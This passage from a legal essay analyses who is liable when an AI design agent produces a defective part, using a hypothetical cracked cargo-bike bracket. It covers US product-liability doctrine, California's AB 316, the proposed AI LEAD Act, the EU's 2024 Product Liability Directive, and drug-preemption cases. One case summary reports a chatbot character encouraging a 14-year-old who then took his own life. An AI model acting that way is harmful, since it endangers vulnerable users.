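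The burden of proof may matter more. In a California risk-benefit case, the rider first shows that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design was not defective. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* still describes this test as harder for plaintiffs to win under than the consumer-expectations test. But the manufacturer's burden gives the bike maker a strong reason to test, since a company that never ran a fatigue analysis has very little evidence to show the jury. Negligence law adds another reason. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, jurors weigh the burden of safety measures against dangers the company knew or should have known about, which include those it had a duty to discover through testing.

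### Alternatives on demand

Design agents could also make the rider's case easier to prove. An injured person once had to pay an engineer to design a better part, but now the rider's expert can give an agent the loads on the fork and have fifty different brackets the next morning. The bike maker's own files may be even more useful, because an agent that searches through many shapes may log them, as the turbine system did. If the log contains a stronger bracket that the agent rejected to save 30 grams, the bike maker could hardly deny that an alternative existed before the sale.

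However, a drawing of an alternative design doesn't prove that it would have worked. The New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions quote a comment on a 1994 draft of section 2(b) that required a "technologically feasible and practical" alternative that would have reduced or prevented the claimant's harm. Even when the technology of the time allowed another design, jurors in New Jersey must still decide whether that design was reasonable and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it.

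The expert would therefore have to pick one of the fifty brackets and show that a machine shop could make it at an acceptable price, that it would survive years of riding without cracking somewhere else, and that it would have prevented this fall. An agent that tests only a static load would repeat the mistake that caused the lawsuit. If the expert finds a clever shape in 2029 with a much better agent, the bike maker can also answer that nobody could have found it in 2026.

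AI makes it much cheaper to find candidate designs, but the cost of proving that one of them works will fall only as fast as the cost of proper testing. For the bracket, the difference is small because the rider can point to the older, heavier version, which has already carried real riders. It would be larger for a part with no predecessor.

Cheap simulation also makes it harder for the bike maker to argue that checking the design would have been an unreasonable burden. If a fatigue simulation costs $200 and the company sells 10,000 bikes, the check costs two cents a bike.

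### Whether a design agent is a product

The rider may also want to sue the model developer, especially if the bike maker is short of money. The rider can claim negligence whether or not the agent is a product, but strict liability applies only to products. The 1998 restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", which seems to exclude software. Berbari and Laws note in *From Code to Courtroom* that Ohio and Tennessee statutes limit products to tangible things, and that courts have often classed websites and apps as services.

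The most useful precedents for engineering drawings are about charts for pilots. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from the crash of a passenger plane approaching Las Vegas. Jeppesen's chart showed the approach from above and from the side. The two drawings seemed to have the same scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. All the written figures were correct, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated the chart as a defective product because its graphics were misleading.

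In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a plane hit a mountain in Alaska. Jeppesen's chart accurately reproduced a faulty approach procedure that the federal government had designed, but the Ninth Circuit still upheld strict liability against Jeppesen. That ruling would help the rider if the developer argued that the agent had merely followed someone else's bad engineering data.

The same court set a limit in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose mushrooms to eat, and they sued the publisher. The court rejected the product liability claim. It compared a chart to a physical tool and a book about using charts to "pure thought and expression". It also suggested in passing that software might be like a chart if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce, which describes the bracket agent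 quite well.

A bracket drawing has much more in common with a navigation chart than with a mushroom guide, because the machine shop follows it line by line and nobody buys it for the ideas. However, Sharkey explains that the Second Circuit treated charts as products because they were mass-produced and reached the user without individual tailoring. Sharkey would apply the same distinction to software, treating off-the-shelf programs as products and custom ones as services. The agent is sold off the shelf, but the drawing is custom-made. Courts exempt engineers and architects from strict liability because they sell professional services, and a developer could argue that its agent provides the same service. The rider should therefore claim that the agent is the defective product and use the drawing as evidence of the defect.

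*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) gives that approach some support. A 14-year-old boy had become attached to a fictional character in a chatbot app and took his own life after the character encouraged him to "come home". His mother sued. Berbari and Laws report that a federal court in Florida let product claims about the app's design continue, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not product claims about what the characters said. This early ruling decided only whether the claims could go forward, so the court did not find that the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had reviewed the decision.

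Other courts have also stopped assuming that software is always a service. In *Doe v. Lyft* (2024), a passenger alleged that the company's app had approved a driver whose photo did not match the driver's license photo. A federal court in Kansas allowed the product claim because the harm came from the way the app verified drivers. In the federal litigation over social media and teenagers, the court examined the platforms feature by feature and accepted several features as products. In November 2025, in *Beyer v. DraftKings*, a federal court in Illinois wrote that the issue "must be treated thoughtfully". Sharkey describes a California state court that instead found product liability unsuitable for social media, partly because users experience a platform differently.

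None of these cases was about a tool that designs physical goods. *Lyft* comes closest, because the complaint there was about a check that did not work. The rider could argue that an agent for load-bearing parts should test for fatigue without being asked, and that a version with this check switched on was a reasonable alternative design. The developer would reply that the rider is complaining about the content of one drawing. I think the rider's argument is stronger, because the missing check is a feature of the agent that affects every customer, and a bracket drawing expresses very little.

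### Parts, tools and components

Even if the agent is a product, a different product injured the rider. Section 5 of the 1998 restatement covers companies that supply components for other firms' products. A supplier is liable for harm caused by a defect in the component itself. It is also liable for harm caused by a defect that arose from integrating a sound component into the finished product, if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration.

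The machine shop supplied a component with a defective design, so in principle the rider has a claim against it. But many courts, at least in negligence cases, excuse a manufacturer that followed the customer's drawing unless the danger was obvious. A weakness that appears only after the part has been loaded many thousands of times is rarely obvious from a drawing.

Sharkey argues that developers of foundation models may be liable for supplying a defective component when other companies build products on those models. This theory fits a robot with the model running inside it, but it fits the bracket less well because no part of the agent is in the bike. The agent is more like a lathe, factory equipment that helped to make the part. A court could still find the agent defective, but the developer would stress that the bike maker had every opportunity to inspect the bracket.

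Customization could help or hurt the developer. If the developer tuned the agent to the bike maker's frames and helped choose the tests, what it supplied looks more like a service, which points away from strict liability. But the same work also looks like substantial participation in the design, which points toward liability under section 5. A general agent looks more like a product, which points toward strict liability, but a developer that sells one and never hears about the bracket has a much better defense under section 5.

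The developer may also have a duty to warn. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had supplied "bare metal" equipment to which others later added parts containing asbestos. The US Supreme Court held that such a manufacturer can have a duty to warn if its product requires the dangerous part and the manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger. Sharkey reads the decision as support for holding AI developers responsible for some risks that their customers introduce. The decision does not bind state courts in ordinary injury cases, because the Court was applying maritime law. The developer could also argue that the bike maker's engineer already knew that metal fatigues. The rider's best reply would be that the engineer did not know the agent had skipped the test.

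### What California's AI statute bars

California Civil Code section 1714.46, often known by its bill number, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm, but expressly keeps their other defenses. It covers the model developer and the bike maker, and probably the engineer.

| Argument by the bike maker | Status under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agent left out the fatigue check on its own, so the agent caused the injury | Barred |
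| A collision broke the bracket, and it would have broken a thicker one too | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of failure | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The developer wrongly told customers that the agent checks for fatigue | Allowed, as evidence of another company's fault |

The first and third arguments can rest on the same facts. A bike maker might show that the agent ran a fatigue check on each of its previous 200 parts but not on this one. The company is allowed to use that history to argue that it could not have foreseen the omission, but not to argue that the agent is to blame. Judges will have to enforce that distinction, and jurors may not notice it.

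The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no example of a defendant successfully using the autonomy defense. The closest attempt was Air Canada's. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered it to pay $812.02. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final statute expressly allows evidence on all three.

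The statute's main effect is to stop a company from shifting blame to a defendant that cannot pay. The rider must still show a defect or carelessness, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it would not make a claim easier to prove. The statute changes especially little in a strict liability case, where the bike maker's lack of fault was already no defense.

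### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether AI is a product but has not done so. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. BillTrack50 listed the last action as the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* showed no votes as of late August 2026, although Senators Peter Welch and Angus King had joined as cosponsors in March. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

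*S. 2937* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would treat an AI system as a product and make its developer strictly liable for harm from a defective one. The bill defines AI systems very broadly. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the definition includes software that uses "other algorithmic or computational methods" to support decisions, so conventional stress-analysis software might qualify.

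The bill's test for a defective design closely follows section 2(b). The claimant must prove a reasonable alternative design unless the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable", which the bill does not define. For the rider, the alternative would be a better agent, since the bill covers the AI system and not the bracket. A jury could also infer a defect from the circumstances if that kind of accident ordinarily results from one.

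The bike maker would be a "deployer" under the bill. It would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. A court would have to dismiss the bike maker from the federal claim if the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bike maker could be held liable in its place. The bill would not obviously remove the rider's state-law claim over the bracket itself, because it displaces state law only where the two conflict.

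The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability for harm from its AI system. That could matter a great deal to a small bike maker. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the bill as a safety net that provides minimal protection, at a time when 38 states had enacted about 100 AI measures in a single year.

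Lawmakers have made other proposals, but most are less relevant to a cracked bracket. In September 2026 Hawley announced a bill that would make AI firms liable for recklessly designing their systems and users liable for recklessly deploying them, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced the bill and that it concerns hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act could matter more because the rider is a third party, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The RISE Act would instead protect some developers whose customers are licensed professionals.

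Federal law could also override some state laws. A June 2026 House draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws. The final wording would determine whether either draft would displace AB 316, or even ordinary tort claims against developers.

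### When the bike maker cannot pay

Suppose the rider's injuries are much worse and a jury awards $1 million. It puts 60 percent of the fault on the bike maker, 30 percent on the model developer and 10 percent on the engineer. The bike maker is bankrupt and uninsured. Researchers have used mock juries to test whether jurors divide blame differently when a person has relied on a machine.

Under joint and several liability, the rider can collect the whole $1 million from the developer. The developer can then ask the engineer for $100,000 and the bike maker for $600,000. It will get little or nothing from the bike maker, so it ends up paying at least 90 percent of the damages even though it had 30 percent of the fault.

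Under several liability, the developer owes $300,000 and the engineer owes $100,000. The rider bears the loss of the bike maker's $600,000 share despite having done nothing wrong.

Some states use rules in between. One divides the bankrupt firm's share among the remaining defendants in proportion to their fault, so the developer would owe $750,000 and the engineer $250,000. California generally applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and several liability to pain and suffering. The table assumes that $700,000 of the award is for economic losses.

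| Rule | Rider collects if the engineer can pay | Rider collects if the engineer has nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Several | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Bankrupt share divided among the others | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint for economic losses only | $820,000 | $790,000 |

California's split rule has an exception for strict product liability. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a bicycle case, a state appeals court held that companies in the same chain of distribution are jointly liable for the full damages. It is uncertain whether a company that supplied a design agent is part of the bike's chain of distribution. If it is, this rider could recover up to $210,000 more.

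The AI LEAD Act would not clearly solve the problem. It makes a developer and a deployer jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint liability normally means paying for more than one's own portion, so a court could read the clause as imposing only several liability. The bill makes the bike maker liable in place of an insolvent developer, but it does not make a developer liable in place of a bankrupt customer.

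As the engineer's employer, the bike maker would have covered the engineer's share, but it is bankrupt. The engineer, who spent ten minutes on the bracket, could therefore owe $100,000 under several liability or the entire $1 million under joint and several liability.

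## The EU directive that treats software and design files as products

If the bike maker sells the same bike in Europe, the rider doesn't have to argue that software is a product, which is one of the hardest arguments in the American case. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own computer or in the cloud. A developer is therefore strictly liable if a defect in its software injures someone. The previous directive, from 1985, defined products as movable items and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether that covered software.

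The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which left products first sold on the 9th under neither set of rules, because the old rules cover only products sold before that date. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. A bike first sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if its bracket cracks in 2028. No court has applied the new text yet, so the main guide to how it would apply to the bracket is its wording, including the recitals, which are non-binding introductory paragraphs that explain the articles.

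### Who is liable without fault

Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops or makes a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. The bike maker is therefore a manufacturer no matter who designed or made the bracket. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and the rider can claim the full amount from either company.

The bracket is a component, so the machine shop could face a claim. But a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. The shop followed the drawing exactly, so this defense should succeed. The directive has no exception for obvious dangers, although many American courts make one.

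The directive imposes liability on parties such as manufacturers, importers and distributors, but not on the engineer who reviews a design. An employee who carelessly approves a bad design may be liable under national negligence law. A freelance engineer who sells design files is more exposed to liability, because the directive treats some of those files as products and their developer as a manufacturer.

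If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the rider can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the rider can sue a company that stores, packs or ships the goods. These rules work well for a bike from Taiwan, but a Californian developer that sells subscriptions to its AI agent online may have no importer and no goods to ship. Unless the developer has a representative in the EU, the rider might win in a European court and then have to collect the money in the United States.

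### Component or tool

A component is any item or digital service that is part of a product or connected to it, such as the software that controls the motor of an electric cargo bike. The design agent is only a tool, as in the American case, because no part of it is in the bike.

That does not protect the developer, since a software tool is a product too. The rider would again argue that the missing fatigue check is a defect in the agent, and that it led to the crack. The developer could reasonably reply that, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", and this agent's execution produced only a design, which people at the bike maker then chose to build.

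The rider's position looks somewhat stronger. The directive also covers files that control machines, and such a file can hurt someone only through the object the machine makes. Legislators who accepted that indirect link for files had little reason to reject it for the software that writes them. The ten-minute review does not reduce the developer's liability to the rider, because the directive rules out reductions for a third party's act or omission. The rider must still prove that the agent's defect was a cause of the injury, and the directive does not define causation.

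A developer might prefer its agent to count as a component, because only component makers can use the machine shop's defense. The developer could then argue that the defect came from the bike maker's instructions, which left out fatigue.

### Files, drawings and horseradish

The agent's output may also be a product. The directive counts digital manufacturing files as products. Such a file is a digital version or template of an object, with the information a machine needs to make it automatically. A recital gives the example of a defective computer-aided design file for a 3D-printed item. Plain information is not a product, and the recitals give the content of e-books and media files and "mere source code" as examples.

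The main precedent on information is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), a summary of a ruling under the old directive. On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

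The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The advice was a service and the paper was only its medium, so the mistake in the advice was not a defect in the paper. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault. The American case about the mushroom encyclopedia had a similar outcome.

A design agent can deliver its work in several forms, and the directive probably treats them differently.

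| What the agent delivers | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A summary saying that the bracket passed its load test | Information | A person reads it and decides what to do, as with the horseradish column |
| A drawing that a machinist reads | Probably information | It does not control a machine |
| A 3D model of the bracket | Probably a product if it goes to a 3D printer; uncertain if a machinist has to program the cutting | The recital's example is a design file for 3D printing |
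| A file that steers a milling machine | Product | It controls the machine automatically |

The same design error could therefore count as a product defect or only as incorrect information, depending on the file format. The machine shop worked from a drawing, so the rider would have trouble arguing that the drawing was a product. The argument would be much easier if the shop had loaded a file directly into its milling machine.

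National law may not clear this up. The German government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), uses a term that literally means "digital design documents". Its definition has the same requirement of automatic control, although the term itself sounds broad enough to include a drawing.

The developer could also cite *Krone* to protect the agent itself, by arguing that a design is advice and the agent merely delivers it. The comparison is weak because a design agent that produces dangerous designs is bad at its job, whereas a newspaper can still be good despite a bad health column.

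The file's status changes little for this rider, because the bike maker is liable for the bike anyway. It matters much more if no company sells the finished part. If a website sells an AI-made bracket file and a cyclist prints the bracket at home, the seller of the file is the obvious defendant. It is less clear whether the AI developer would be liable as the file's manufacturer, because a court could decide that whoever typed the request developed the file.

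### How safe the bracket has to be

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard resembles the American consumer-expectations test, and the rider does not have to present an alternative design. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's expected lifespan, foreseeable misuse and the needs of the intended users. People buy cargo bikes to carry heavy loads for years, so a bracket that cracks within months would almost certainly be defective. A warning sticker would not have protected the bike maker from liability, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

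The recitals would also let a court find a product defective without examining it, if another product from the same production series has already proved defective. That would help the owners of other bikes with this bracket. However, the passage is about products that people expect to be especially safe, such as life-sustaining medical devices, and a court may not extend it to bicycles.

Whether the agent is defective depends on what safety the public may expect from design software, which is not yet settled. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm, so the developer cannot excuse itself by saying it did not expect what the agent did. The position under California's AB 316 is close to this. The developer also stays responsible for its updates. If the agent ran fatigue checks when the bike maker bought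 it and a later update removed them, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent was sound when sold.

If the rider shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that it was defective. The EU's AI Act will add such rules for high-risk AI systems, but *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legislators have delayed a core part of the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) lists the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

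The postponed duties are not in force until those dates, so the rider cannot yet use a developer's failure to meet them to trigger the presumption. The duties may never help with the bracket, because an agent that only designs parts may not count as high-risk. The rider is more likely to succeed with the general product safety rules that already apply to the bike.

### Getting the evidence and proving the case

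The rider normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Most of the evidence is in the companies' files, so once the rider has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the directive requires the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The rider could ask for the agent's log, the load simulation and the record of the ten-minute review. Judges can make the defendant present technical material in an understandable form and can restrict access to trade secrets. If the defendant does not disclose the relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product is defective.

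This right covers only the defendant's own evidence. If the rider sues only the bike maker, the directive gives no access to the developer's test results, which is a good reason to sue both. The right also doesn't help if the company never made the record. The recitals support a presumption of defect when a product lacks a legally required logging function, but the directive has no general penalty for keeping poor records of design reviews.

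Three more presumptions can help the rider:

- If an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, the court presumes a defect. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.
- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- If proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the rider shows they are likely.

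A bracket that cracks on an ordinary street is much like the exploding bottle. The rider may not need the rule on complexity in a claim against the bike maker, because an expert can test the bracket, but the rule could decide a claim against the developer. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and the rider would not have to explain how the agent works.

If an expert puts the chance that the agent's defect caused the crack at 65 percent, the rider would normally lose in a country where judges require near certainty. Under the complexity rule, the rider would probably win unless the developer rebutted the presumption, although the directive does not define "likely" as a specific probability.

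Under the directive, a claimant must still show that a defect is likely. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's commentary from June 2026, therefore overstates the change when it warns that makers of complex products will have to prove them safe without the claimant first proving a defect. Jones Day also reports that Sweden sees the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, although the aim, according to the recitals, is to avoid doing so. The directive does not define "plausibility", "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulties". According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a business group called the European Justice Forum has asked the European Commission for guidance.

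National procedures could also affect how claims turn out. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to compile new documents from its existing information. Finland's draft limits such orders to how a company presents existing evidence, and doesn't allow courts to enforce them with fines.

### Defenses, exemptions and contracts

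A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. The defense would fail for the bracket, because engineers have studied metal fatigue since the nineteenth century and can simulate it routinely. The bike maker's lack of fatigue software would not change this, nor would an inability to explain why the agent skipped the test, as long as someone could have discovered the weakness in the bracket.

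Better AI may make it harder for manufacturers to defend themselves by showing that a flaw was undiscoverable. They will struggle to show this if an AI agent already on the market could have found the flaw.

Some countries do not allow the defense at all. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude it, and they may remove it for specific types of product if the public interest justifies this. Inside Privacy counted nine countries that had chosen to keep the defense as of August 2026, among them Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft law continued to exclude it.

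Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. If the agent relies on a free stress-analysis program written by volunteers, and a bug in it hides the danger, the volunteers are not liable, but the company that built the program into its agent is liable for the agent.

An AI model that a company gives away while earning money from related services is a harder case. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) considers a similar question about free tools on a company's website and suspects that the business context matters more than the tools being free. The directive partly supports this view, because it treats software supplied in exchange for personal data as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

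Neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude liability to the injured person. A country therefore may not cap the damages, and a clause like Autodesk's would not defeat the rider's claim in Europe either.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. Suppose the rider delivers parcels for a company and is carrying a phone and a camera in the front box.

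| Loss | Can the owner recover it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The rider's medical bills and lost income | Yes |
| The rider's pain and suffering | If national law compensates it |
| The bike itself | No |
| The rider's phone, for work and private use | Yes, even if it is cheap, because the old €500 threshold is gone |
| The rider's camera, for work only | No |
| Private photos on the phone | Yes, if losing or restoring them costs money |
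| Work files on the phone | No |
| The delivery company's lost business | No |

The directive also excludes purely financial losses, even when the claimant is an individual. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm that sells under its own brand an AI agent that handles money is strictly liable if the agent injures people, but not if it loses their savings.

Time limits matter a great deal for fatigue failures. The rider has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the identity of the responsible company. The right to compensation also ends ten years after the product first went on the market, unless the rider has already sued. This limit rises to 25 years only if the injury itself is slow to appear, as some diseases are, so a slowly growing crack does not extend it. If the bracket breaks in its eleventh year, the rider's claim under the directive has already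 expired, even though the design was weak from the start.

### National laws and the withdrawn directive

EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October. Reed Smith lists eleven other countries that had drafts before the German vote, including Italy, the Netherlands and Poland, and some may have adopted their laws since.

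Austria will probably miss the deadline. Januschewsky found that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A rider in a country that misses the deadline would probably have to rely on the old national law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Judges would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

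In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, as part of what Stanciuc describes as a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. Without the directive, a delivery company that loses business, or a rider who wants to sue a careless engineer, depends on ordinary national law.

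Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that its withdrawal left. In an October debate, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, where the manufacturer has to pay. The new directive already makes manufacturers pay when defective software injures someone. A further law would add protection for financial losses and for harm during testing before a product goes on the market, which van Sparrentak also wants to cover. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the center-right, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates companies and does not give injured people a right to damages.

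The courts will take years to settle what the directive leaves open. In *Krone*, almost four and a half years passed between the horseradish column and the ruling. If a bracket cracks in June 2027 and the case moves at the same pace, the Court of Justice might decide in late 2031 whether the drawing was a product. The Commission has to evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030, possibly before the court has ruled.

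## Drugs and circuits, where regulation and contract change the answer

Suppose one AI system designs a drug that destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, and another designs a chip that gets a few rare divisions wrong. Ordinary testing could easily miss both faults. The patient has the kind of injury that tort law exists to compensate, but American drug law may still block a claim about the drug's design. The chip's buyer can prove what is wrong with the design but has usually lost only money, so the contract determines how much the buyer can recover.

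### Special rules for drug designs

Many useful drugs harm some of the people who take them. Section 402A, the classic American statement of strict liability, has an official note called comment k that exempts "unavoidably unsafe" products from strict liability if the manufacturer makes them properly and gives a proper warning. Its best-known example is the rabies vaccine, which could have terrible side effects but was much less dangerous than rabies. The note also mentions experimental drugs, whose safety nobody can yet guarantee.

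States disagree about which drugs qualify. California exempts the design of every prescription drug, according to Justice Groban (2026), writing for the majority of the state's Supreme Court in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. A patient there has to prove that the company designed the drug carelessly. New Hampshire decides case by case. The manufacturer must first show that its drug is highly useful and that no feasible alternative design would have avoided the danger, according to Justice Sotomayor (2013), dissenting at the US Supreme Court in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Company, Inc. v. Karen L. Bartlett*.

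An AI search could make that hard to show. Suppose the company's system ranked 400 molecules from least to most predicted liver damage, and the company developed the third because it was easier to manufacture. In New Hampshire, the company would have to explain why the first was not a feasible alternative. It would probably answer, with some justification, that a good prediction does not show that a molecule would work as a drug. Most of the proteins that OpenAI's model designed did not even attach to their targets.

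Section 6(c) of the 1998 restatement makes design claims much harder for patients to win. It treats a drug's design as defective only if reasonable doctors who knew its risks and benefits "would not prescribe the drug or medical device for any class of patients". If a drug is a bad choice for 950 patients out of 1,000 but the best choice for the other 50, its design is not defective. A safer molecule that exists only in the company's computer hardly matters under this test, because no doctor can prescribe it. Few courts have adopted section 6(c), and Nebraska's Supreme Court rejected it in 2000.

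### Why approval can block a design claim

Karen Bartlett took sulindac, a generic painkiller, for a sore shoulder. She had a rare skin reaction that turned 60 to 65 percent of her body into an open wound and left her nearly blind, according to Bowman and Brooke, a law firm that defends manufacturers. A New Hampshire jury found the drug unreasonably dangerous and awarded her about $21 million. In 2013 the US Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four.

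According to Justia's summary of *Mut. Pharma. Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), state law required the manufacturer to make sulindac safer by changing either the drug or its warning. The company could change neither, because federal law requires a generic drug to have the same active ingredient and label as the brand-name original. Sulindac was also too simple a molecule to redesign. Since the company could not obey both laws, federal law displaced, or preempted, the state claim.

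The lower court had reasoned that the company could have stopped selling sulindac. The majority answered that a company does not have to leave the market to satisfy both sets of rules. According to InsureReinsure's account of the ruling, almost any company could leave the market, so preemption of this kind would hardly ever apply if that option counted.

Sotomayor objected that the state had only ordered the company to pay people injured by an unreasonably dangerous drug, not to change anything. Damages give a company an incentive to change its product, but it can obey federal law and still pay them. The objection is persuasive if the main purpose of strict liability is compensation. She conceded, though, that New Hampshire's law is also meant to influence what companies sell.

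AI-designed drugs will mostly be new drugs, not generics, and it is less clear how far *Bartlett* protects new drugs. Bowman and Brooke argue that it protects them equally, because changing a molecule creates a different drug that needs its own approval. A federal appeals court took a similar view in 2015 in *Yates v. Ortho-McNeil-Janssen*, a case about a contraceptive patch. The court also rejected the argument that the company should have chosen a safer design before applying for approval, because it required too many guesses, including whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have approved the other design. A federal court in Louisiana disagreed the following year and allowed such a claim.

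For an AI-designed drug, that disagreement may decide the case. The system picks a molecule years before anyone applies for approval, and at that stage no federal rule stops the company from picking another. If courts follow *Yates*, the patient cannot use the 400 rejected candidates to attack the design, but if they follow the Louisiana court, those candidates could be the patient's best evidence.

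A patient who cannot sue the drug company might sue the model developer instead, since the developer needs no permission from the FDA to improve its software. The developer would reply that years of trials and an FDA decision came between its model and the injury. The patient's claim is untested, and it looks weak unless the model's output omitted or misreported a known danger.

### Why approval often does not block a warning claim

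Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant tried to inject Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, directly into a vein, but the drug reached an artery and caused gangrene. Doctors had to amputate her forearm. The label warned about injection into an artery but did not tell clinicians to use a drip, which almost eliminates the risk. The jury awarded $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for an earlier settlement with the clinic.

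In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the manufacturer's argument that the FDA's approval of the label should end the case. An FDA regulation lets the maker of a brand-name drug add or strengthen a warning before getting the agency's approval, so the company could have obeyed both federal and state law. It also had good reason to strengthen the warning, because there had been at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s.

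The difference from *Bartlett* is whether the company could have made the change on its own. A brand-name manufacturer can strengthen a label but cannot change the molecule. It can still defend itself by showing that it gave the FDA all the relevant information and that the agency would have refused a stronger warning. Since *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), a judge, not a jury, decides whether that defense succeeds.

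AI may increase what companies have to warn about. A company needs new information to change a label without prior approval, but a new analysis of old data can qualify. Suppose an AI system finds in ten-year-old trial records that patients with a certain gene had liver trouble. The company may then be able to change the label, and if it doesn't, a patient it failed to warn could argue that it should have. This gives the company a reason not to look, the same one Ramakrishnan sees for AI developers.

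Generic manufacturers cannot change their labels, so a patient who takes a generic drug usually has no failure-to-warn claim against its maker. In California, the brand-name manufacturer may be liable instead. Groban notes that its duty to warn also covers the risks of generic versions, because generic makers must copy its label.

The US Supreme Court reached a different result for pesticides in 2026, when it held that federal law barred warning claims over the weed killer Roundup, according to Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*. That may not change much for drugs, because pesticide law expressly forbids states to add their own labelling requirements, and Congress has never passed a similar clause for prescription drugs.

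### Injuries before approval

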